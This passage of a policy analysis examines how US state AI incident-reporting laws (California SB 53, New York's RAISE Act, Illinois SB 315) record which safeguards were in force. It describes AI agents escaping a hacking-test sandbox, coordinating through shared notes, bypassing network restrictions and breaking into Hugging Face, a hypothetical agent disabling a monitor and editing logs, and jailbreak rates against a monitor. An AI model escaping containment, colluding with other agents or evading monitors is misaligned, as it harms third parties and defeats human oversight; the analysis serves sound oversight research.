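If a coding agent inside a company switches off a monitor and edits its activity log to hide this, the first four conditions are met. The fifth is a matter of judgement, because the law does not specify a baseline for the increase in risk. One plausible baseline is the developer's own earlier risk assessment. Each report would then show the state that the assessment had been too optimistic, which is the information needed to judge calibration. Using this baseline would also give a company a reason to decide that the risk had not materially increased.

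The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer, so deception during a test of hacking skills could still be reportable.

These definitions leave out most failures of the safeguards against misuse. In Model K's near miss, a request for help with a biological weapon got past the classifier. California would not require a report of this, since nobody was harmed and the model did not deceive its developer. Even if the user had gone on to kill 30 people, it is not clear that any of the four definitions would apply. The EU Code sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting the theft of a model's weights, but California requires a report only once the theft leads to an injury.

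An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents. To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the final votes. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* notes that, as a result, companies have to report hacking only when it causes physical harm.

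State officials have since confirmed that the threshold is high. The Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to a September 2026 report by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### Deadlines and the four fields of a report

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the developer must even then still report to the Office within the 15 days.

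The reporting section of the law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, sets out four things that the Office's reporting mechanism must include:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a "short and plain statement" describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The required items do not include the model version, the tier in force, the exposure or the cause. A developer may mention the model and its safeguards in the statement, but it doesn't have to. In the EU, signatories of the Code must send the AI Office a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving an incident. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, but this is optional. A developer that needs a month to find out which safeguard failed could therefore file a complete report on time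 without identifying the safeguard.

The field for internal use helps a little, because developers often run models inside the company with different safeguards. It would not help with Model K, because both of its tiers covered external use.

Developers submit incident reports and their summaries of risk from internal use through a secure online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes on the website of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. Members of the public can also use it to report incidents, which could raise the detection rate, since a victim or security researcher may notice something the developer missed. But outsiders rarely know which safeguards were running, and the Office only has to review developers' reports.

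The Office could probably improve the data without new legislation. The law specifies what the reporting mechanism must include, and its wording doesn't prevent the Office from adding optional fields for the model version, the safeguards that were running and the amount of use. It is less clear whether the Office could penalise a developer for leaving these fields blank.

### Looking for the safeguards in other documents

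SB 53 requires three other kinds of document that could show which safeguards were in force.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Information about safeguards | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed at least once a year; material changes published within 30 days | General approach to mitigating catastrophic risk | The public, with redactions |
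| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Restrictions on use; from large developers, summaries of risk assessments and other steps taken under the framework | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Whatever the summary of the risk assessment mentions | Officials with a need to know |

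#### The frontier AI framework

The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, which may have several tiers, and how the developer applies mitigations after assessing a model against those thresholds. An official who knew which threshold a model had reached could look up the planned safeguards. SB 53 makes this plan more dependable than a voluntary one, because a large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The ban on such statements exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

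The law does not prescribe how detailed a framework must be. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, so it cannot show which safeguards were running on one model on a particular day. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, so if one reports an incident, the state may have nothing to compare the report with.

#### The transparency report

The transparency report covers a specific model, and a system card, the safety document that developers commonly publish with a new model, can serve as one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a detailed example, describes a two-stage monitor for this coding agent. A fast classifier picks out material about cybersecurity, and a slower model then judges whether it is dangerous. OpenAI set the first stage to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity material. On deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 88.8% of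 the model's answers that it should have caught.

Multiplying the two figures gives the share of dangerous answers that both stages would catch:

0.90 × 0.888 ≈ 0.80

About one dangerous answer in five would therefore get past the monitor. This estimate is rough, because OpenAI measured the two stages on different samples, and the second sample was harder than normal use. The model's own refusals and the company's checks on suspicious accounts provide further protection. Calibration needs stated expectations like this one, but incident reports under SB 53 cannot test it, because a dangerous answer that gets past the monitor is not a critical safety incident unless catastrophic harm follows.

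The card also describes deliberate attempts to defeat the monitor. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours and found six complete universal jailbreaks, which worked on all six sample requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI said that more skilled groups succeeded faster, so the protection a tier provides depends a good deal on who is attacking it.

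Even such a detailed card does not show which safeguards applied to a given user. People who often used the riskier cybersecurity functions had to verify their identity to keep access to them. OpenAI also sent some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, so an incident in a GPT-5.3-Codex session might have involved that model instead.

The report can also go out of date. A developer must issue a new one when it releases a substantially modified version of a model, and its own framework describes how it decides what is substantial. Replacing a separate classifier might not count as a substantial modification, just as it might not require an update to the EU's Model Report.

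#### The summaries of risk from internal use

An official could match an incident marked as internal use to the developer's summary for the same quarter. This is the most promising link in the Californian system, because the EU Code does not require a Model Report until a model is about to go on the market. However, SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but not a list of the safeguards or the dates they changed.

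A quarterly summary can also combine incidents that happened under different safeguards. For example, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of GPT-6 Astra with tools after 7 August 2026. Incidents on 3 August and 20 August would fall into the same summary, and the official could separate them only if OpenAI had included the date of the change.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 showed that outsiders can disagree about a model's safeguards even when they have OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the model's system card. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity under the framework. OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the High threshold.

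Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against misalignment for any model with High cybersecurity risk. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

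OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. In the system card, it had called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it meant the framework to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on proxy tests and its internal experts' judgement.

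The Midas Project also said that OpenAI could not prove its new model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

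The system card partly supports both positions. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that the old wording could give the impression that the safeguards were required regardless of autonomy, so the Midas Project's reading was at least reasonable. OpenAI also admits that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy. But it was open about what it was doing. It monitored internal use of the model after the fact and stated that such monitoring would not be adequate for a full report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment.

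There was therefore little disagreement about which safeguards were running, but OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about which ones the framework required. This would affect any attempt at calibration, because two researchers could agree on every fact and still count different numbers of failures. Suppose that GPT-5.3-Codex had caused three incidents inside OpenAI. A researcher who accepted OpenAI's reading would count three failures of the required safeguards. One who accepted the Midas Project's reading would count none, because the required safeguards were missing. The incidents would then be evidence about OpenAI's compliance, not about how well those safeguards work.

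An incident report could avoid this problem by listing the measures that were running, such as "internal monitoring after the fact, no blocking", instead of naming a tier. The researchers could then calculate a rate for that set of measures without having to interpret the framework first.

After the intrusions of July 2026, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had complied with the same requirement (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026).

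### Who can see the reports

Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use are both exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets people request state documents. The Office of Emergency Services must also limit access to anything related to internal use to staff with a specific need to know. This could make it harder to link incident reports to internal-use summaries, because someone has to read them together. An analyst assigned to compare them would presumably have a need to know, but the Office would have to create that job.

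The Office and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before they do, they must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law does not provide for sharing the reports with outside researchers.

This secrecy makes it hard even for lawmakers to tell whether the system works. At the August 2026 hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. The lack of public reports could mean that no reportable incidents occurred, that developers did not report them, or that the Office has reports it has not published.

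SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a violation of the law's disclosure rules. This provides a partial check on companies, because an employee could reveal that a company detected an incident and did not report it. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection before the bill passed.

#### The yearly report

From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. According to the Assembly committee, the report will not identify the developers involved. California's register of agency reports does not yet list a report (*Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

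The invented example below shows what information aggregation can remove. It assumes that three developers reported more than the law requires, including which model was involved, how it was monitored and how much it was used.

| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Yearly report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 February | 2 May | 20 June | During the year |
| Developer | A | B | C | Removed |
| Kind of incident | Deception | Deception | Deception | Deception: 3 |
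| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Internal use: 3 |
| Model version | K 2.1 | Q 4.0 | R 1.3 | Removed |
| Monitoring | Blocks actions in real time | Reviews logs afterwards | Reviews logs afterwards | Removed |
| Agent hours under that monitoring | 8 million | 1 million | 1 million | Removed |

A reader of the yearly report would learn only that there were three incidents. An official with the individual reports can calculate that there was one incident in eight million hours under real-time blocking and two in two million hours under later review, a rate eight times as high. Three incidents are too few to be sure of the difference. If the two kinds of monitoring were equally good, a result at least this unfavourable to later review would occur about one time in ten. But the official would know what to look for the following year.

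The law does not say how the Office of Emergency Services must group the incidents. Like the AI Office, the Office of Emergency Services could publish the number of incidents and hours for each kind of monitoring without naming companies, with the same risk that readers would guess which companies were involved.

If the first yearly report contains no incidents, it will provide little evidence about whether safeguards work. Without data on exposure, such as how much the models were used, nobody could calculate even an upper limit on the incident rate. The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also so narrow that many safeguards could have failed without producing a reportable incident.

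### A federal rule in place of the state report

SB 53 lets a federal rule take the place of the report to California. The process has three steps:

1. The Office of Emergency Services adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
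2. A developer declares to the Office that it intends to comply with the federal rule instead.
3. California treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law.

The Office must revoke the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies. Because the Office can designate guidance documents, California could make a voluntary federal standard binding on any developer that chose it.

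The federal rule does not have to require developers to send reports to California. If half of the developers switched to reporting under the federal rule, the number of incidents in the state's yearly report could halve with no change in safety. Anyone comparing the years would need to know which developers had switched and when, and an anonymised report might not include that.

The federal government had taken some steps towards such a system by November 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's AI task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. These voluntary practices would probably not be equivalent to California's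 duty to report within 15 days.

The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would set a 72-hour reporting deadline. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, three of the bill's four triggers for a critical safety incident do not require harm. Such a federal system could collect far more evidence about safeguards than California does, but California would benefit only if the federal agency shared that evidence.

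### The case for a narrow law

Supporters of the narrow design wanted to learn about serious dangers without slowing the industry down. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) presented the law as "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust while innovation continued. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut down a dangerous model. OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom in an August letter that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

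A low threshold could also overwhelm a small office with uninformative reports. On difficult test examples, only 24.1% of the answers that the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor flagged were dangerous, or about three false alarms for every correct one. If each alarm led to a report, officials would spend most of their time on harmless conversations. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold on similar grounds, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

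The other main arguments are about candour and security, as in the EU. Together, these are good reasons to keep reports confidential and to leave out unconfirmed alarms, but weaker reasons to leave out confirmed safeguard failures that happened to cause no harm. The burden of reporting does not justify the missing fields either, since the developer usually has that information already.

The narrow definition may also discourage developers from reporting candidly. Every reportable incident in California involves death, injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceived its developer in a dangerous way, so any report is a serious admission. A single report would be less damaging if developers also routinely reported minor failures.

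A state can also require a narrow set of reports and encourage others voluntarily. The expert group that Newsom convened after the SB 1047 veto recommended mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also considers mandatory thresholds alongside voluntary channels. SB 53 adopted part of this approach by letting the public report and encouraging developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the computing threshold. But it does not invite reports of near misses, where voluntary reporting would add the most.

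### Proposals to widen the law

In August 2026, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reported that the company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition would include events that ended without harm.

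OpenAI's definition would cover escapes from test environments that threaten other companies, but not a request for help with a biological weapon that safeguards missed, or an agent that sabotages its developer's own research. The new reports would mostly provide data on how well isolation and monitoring work during development. The proposal came in the last days of the legislative session, when it was uncertain whether lawmakers had time to act on it.

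In September, the research organisation GovAI went further in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases. Its most useful proposal for linkage may be to specify what data developers must preserve. SB 53 requires them to keep the unredacted versions of published documents for five years, but has no rule on keeping logs that would show which safeguards were running. GovAI also suggests trialling safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection when they report early and candidly. This could offset the deterrent effect of a wider reporting duty.

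#### The Carnegie report

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. The law therefore trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government the means to verify their claims about how well those safeguards work.

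The report lists triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also says the state will need to ensure that "sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government".

Verifying that a safeguard is effective requires knowing what happened while it was running. Given the law's purpose as the report describes it, sufficient information should therefore include the safeguards in force and the amount of use, as well as a description of the event. These details would also help with triage. An official who receives two reports of deception should probably prioritize the one in which every planned safeguard was on, because other companies may rely on the same safeguards. One of the report's contributors, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which will make many of these choices.

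#### The Government Operations Agency report

Eight days later, the California Government Operations Agency released recommendations for changing the law, after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency proposes to "expand safety incident reporting," require companies to have independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement does not specify which additional incidents would be reportable or what the reports would contain.

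Two of the other recommendations could improve calibration as much as a wider definition would. The first is for the state, instead of each company, to set baseline safety standards. If those standards included named safeguards, developers could refer to the same measures in their incident reports, and officials could combine the reports. The second is independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. An outside verifier could confirm which safeguards were running before an incident, so the state would not have to rely on the developer's account afterwards. California has already passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for outside verifiers.

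The Legislature would have to act to widen the definition of a critical safety incident. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review some of the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department could recommend that more companies report, but its mandate does not cover what they report.

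## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. New York's legislators first passed a bill with a much broader definition, which would have made many near misses reportable.

### The definition of June 2025

Both chambers passed the bill on 12 June 2025, according to Open States, a database of state legislation. The text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required large developers to report every "safety incident". The term covered any known case of critical harm, meaning at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. It also covered four other kinds of event, if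 they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls";
- unauthorised use of a model.

None of the four required that anyone be harmed. A failed safeguard was reportable on its own if the failure was critical and showed that the risk had increased.

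Model K's near miss, in which a request for help with a biological weapon got past the classifier, shows how the test might have worked. A classifier is a technical control, but the bill did not define a critical failure. If the user had found a way to disguise almost any request from the classifier, the developer would have had little excuse for not reporting it. But the developer could reasonably have decided not to report a single oddly worded request that the classifier missed and later monitoring caught.

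The final law dropped all four kinds of event and adopted California's definition. Under that definition, only a model's deception of its developer can be reportable before any harm occurs.

| Event that harms nobody | June 2025 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable |
| A classifier fails badly and the model gives dangerous answers | Reportable on the same condition | Not reportable |
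| A model escapes from a test environment | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable only if it meets the test for deception |
| A model hides its actions from its developer's monitors | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable if it meets the test for deception |

The June bill would have been less useful for linking incidents to safeguards. A report needed only the date, the reasons the event qualified and a short statement describing it. But developers would have had to keep their full safety protocol, with the dates of every revision, for as long as the model was deployed and five years afterwards. State officials could have asked to see it and looked up the version that applied on the day of an incident, though a protocol, like a frontier AI framework, records only what a developer planned to do.

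### The rewriting of the bill

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). She signed it on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. New York governors often use such rewrites, called "chapter amendments", to avoid a veto (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

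Hochul's opening proposal was close to a copy of SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). It gave companies 15 days to report an incident and required a report only if the incident had definitely happened. Legislators won back the June bill's 72-hour deadline and its duty to report when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened, and they gained a new oversight office. They lost a ban on releasing unsafe models and a test of company size based on computing costs instead of revenue. They also ended up with a narrower definition of an incident, which was a greater loss than the other two for anyone who wants data on safeguards.

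Hochul's objection was partly valid, because "critical failure" is vague and AI agents constantly take small steps that no user requested. But legislators could have made the definition more specific without limiting it to harm. For example, it could have covered any confirmed case in which a named safeguard failed to stop what its developer built it to stop.

On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed the amendment, which replaced the June text with a new article. The duty to report now covers every frontier developer, not just those that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training. But the Attorney General can seek penalties only from large frontier developers, and the maximum penalty for a first failure to report fell from $10 million to $1 million.

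### The duty from January 2027

Under the final text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, the 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or from when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The law joins these with "or", but the sensible reading is that the earlier one counts, because otherwise a company could delay its report by delaying its determination.

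Suppose engineers find strong signs on 1 March that a model has deceived them in a reportable way. They confirm it on 10 March and work out on 20 March which safeguard failed. New York's report is due by 4 March. If "discovering" an incident means confirming it, California's report is due by 25 March and could include the cause. In both states, the developer "may" file an amended report but does not have to. New York's shorter deadline is better for warning the authorities but worse for learning about safeguards, unless someone asks for the missing details later.

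Some reports based on a reasonable belief will be false alarms. A developer that later finds no incident occurred has no duty to say so, and the office would have to remove such cases before calculating a rate.

Under *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the codified version of this part of the law, the report has the same four fields as California's. It therefore also has no field for the model version, the tier in force or the exposure.

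Reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers fund the office through a levy. The office is still small and made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

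Unlike California, New York requires developers that choose to follow an approved federal reporting rule instead of the state's to keep sending it incident reports. They must give the state a copy of each report the federal rule requires at the same time as they send the original to the federal government. New York's incident count should therefore not drop merely because companies switch to the federal system.

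### Whether DIGIT could require the tier in force

DIGIT has a stronger legal basis than California's Office of Emergency Services for requiring developers to state which safeguards were running. Section 1429 of the law lets it "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that this would help safety and transparency. One example in the law of what these requirements might cover is "post-critical safety incident information".

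A developer that objected would point out that the legislature wrote "consider" instead of saying that the office may impose additional requirements. The legislature also chose four fields and asked for only a "short and plain statement", so a long questionnaire might seem to go beyond implementing the law.

The better reading is that DIGIT can require the information. An office needs no statutory permission to think about a requirement, so the sentence would be pointless unless it let DIGIT adopt one. The section's heading is "Rulemaking authority", and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the power as broad. An official would also naturally want to know which safeguards were running during an incident and which one failed.

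A rule could require a follow-up report, perhaps 60 days after the first, that identifies the model version, the safeguards running on the copy involved, and which of them failed. This would also solve the problem of the 72-hour deadline. The rule could also require the number of hours that configuration was used in the month of the incident. Regular usage figures for tiers with no incidents would be harder to justify as incident information, so to require them DIGIT would have to rely on the words "including but not limited to", which introduce the list of examples.

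A rule on near misses would be the most vulnerable in court, because the legislature passed a definition that covered many of them and then replaced it. A judge could conclude that the legislature had decided against collecting reports of near misses.

DIGIT could also get information from the disclosure statement that every large developer must file to operate in New York. The statement must "contain all the information required by the office", and developers must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially. If DIGIT could ask for each model's safeguard configurations, the renewals would form a dated record of major changes, which neither California's documents nor the EU's Model Reports reliably provide. But the items the law lists are names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a court might well decide that DIGIT can ask only for similar information.

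### Confidentiality and the yearly report

Incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom of information law. The summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send every three months seem to be exempt too, although the exemption cites the wrong section for them, probably by mistake. Inside the office, only staff "authorized to know" may see material on internal use.

DIGIT can share reports more freely than its Californian counterpart. It may consider risks to trade secrets and security when it does so, whereas California's officials must strongly consider them. It may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", which the law does not limit to New York or the federal government, but outside researchers still have no access.

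From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must also include "any information that the office deems relevant to frontier model safety", apart from trade secrets and other sensitive material. Under that wording, DIGIT could include incident rates by type of safeguard, if it has collected the figures to calculate them.

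### What Illinois adds

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law and the first to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's. The duties to publish a frontier AI framework and undergo audits begin a year later.

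The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The act doesn't set a separate starting point for a determination, which avoids the ambiguity in New York's law. The agency must publish its own anonymised yearly report by 1 January 2029.

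The audit is the main way Illinois's law helps link incidents to the safeguards in place. Each year, an outside auditor must check whether a large developer has complied with the part of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Since developers must follow their own frameworks, the auditor should check whether they applied the safeguards they had planned. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation. If a developer's framework required real-time blocking for internal agents and the auditor found that the blocking had been off until May, an official could treat a March incident as evidence about the missing safeguard rather than as a failure of the planned tier.

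However, the auditor does not have to list the safeguards in force on each date. There is also no requirement for anyone to check whether the developer reported every incident it found, because incident reporting is in a different part of the law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so outsiders may learn about deviations even though they cannot see incident reports.

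Illinois also requires the risk summaries in large developers' transparency reports to be machine-readable. This would make it easier to compare companies' stated safeguards and to notice when those safeguards change.

Illinois restricts access to internal-use assessments more tightly than New York does, allowing only staff with a "specific need to know" to see them. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the law does not extend this permission to internal-use summaries. An Illinois analyst with access could compare an incident with that quarter's summary, but probably could not send the summary to a colleague in New York. The law also gives the agency no general rulemaking power like New York's, so it would be harder for the agency to require incident reports to state which safeguard tier was in force.

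### Pooling reports from three states

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' core requirements as substantially the same. A shared definition makes their reports easy to combine, but the combined data would consist largely of three copies of each report. The large developers offer the same models across the country, so most incidents will be reportable in all three states.

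The yearly summaries will not show which incidents are copies. Suppose that, for the same year, California lists three deception incidents, New York four and Illinois three. If each count is correct, the number of separate incidents lies between the largest count and the sum:

4 ≤ separate incidents ≤ 10

The lower figure is more plausible, but a reader could not confirm it. Someone who added the counts and divided by nationwide use could report a rate two and a half times too high.

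Small differences between the laws could also make the counts disagree. If a developer confirms an incident on 28 December 2027, it must report it to New York by 31 December but has until 12 January to report it to California. The two states could then list the same incident in different years. New York's count might also include a false alarm that a developer reported because it reasonably believed an incident had occurred, but never had to report in California.

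A shared incident number would solve most of this. The developer could generate a random number and put it on all three reports, and each state could print the numbers in its summary without naming the company. DIGIT could probably require the number by rule, and the other two states could add an optional field for it. A reader could then count four incidents instead of guessing between four and ten.

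Officials could also match the full reports. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's law allows DIGIT to send its reports to California and Illinois, whose officials could compare them with their own without sending anything back. They would first need to determine whether their public records laws protect the copies, because New York's exemption does not bind other states. The federal government could also match the reports, since all three laws allow officials to send it incident reports.

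Matched reports would help with a problem that a single state cannot solve, which is estimating how many incidents nobody reported. All three states accept reports from the public. If people report to different states independently, the overlap between two lists gives an estimate of the total:

estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / incidents on both lists

If members of the public report 12 real incidents to California and 8 to New York, with 4 on both lists, the estimated total is 24 (12 × 8 ÷ 4). The lists contain 16 separate incidents, so the public reported about two thirds of the estimated total. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method would not work with developers' own reports, because a company will normally report an incident to every state or to none. The lists would overlap almost completely, however many incidents the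 company had left out. Even with public reports, famous incidents are more likely to reach both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts with similar core elements. If both states enacted the same reporting duty, one incident could appear in five anonymised summaries.

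## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. California did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU did. Even so, the two companies published enough for an outsider to fill in most of the record needed to judge a safeguard tier.

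### The incident by date

The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI names two models that took part. An internal research prototype, which the company never meant to release, did most of the damage, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, had a smaller role. Both ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access.

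The trouble began in May, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in an internal software service. By 26 May, some had used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed part of this. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The service went down on 4 July, and the next day OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The company rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July.

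By 8 July, agents had bypassed the new restrictions through a previously unknown flaw in the same service and regained internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems. They ran code on 41 of its production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single worker to administrator access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

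Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. It counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A later account, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days. METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to Mission Local, they concluded that around 1,200 agents found the shared notes and 700 joined the attack.

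OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI to unexpected activity in its research network. On 20 July, it found credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside company's platform. Hugging Face had already identified those credentials as stolen. OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July and published the technical report on 26 August.

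### Safeguards during the test

OpenAI turned off or reduced several safeguards so that the test would measure everything the models could do. The table lists the safeguards OpenAI described and what can be learned about each from the incident.

| Safeguard | State during the test | Evidence from the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests | Off | None |
| The models' own refusals | Reduced | Little |
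| Production system prompts (standing instructions to stay within bounds) | Absent | None |
| Auto-review, in which another model checks risky actions | Absent | None |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Not running on this test | None |
| Sandbox and network controls | On | Agents got past them |
| Security monitoring of the research network | On | Raised alerts, but did not lead OpenAI to stop the agents in time |

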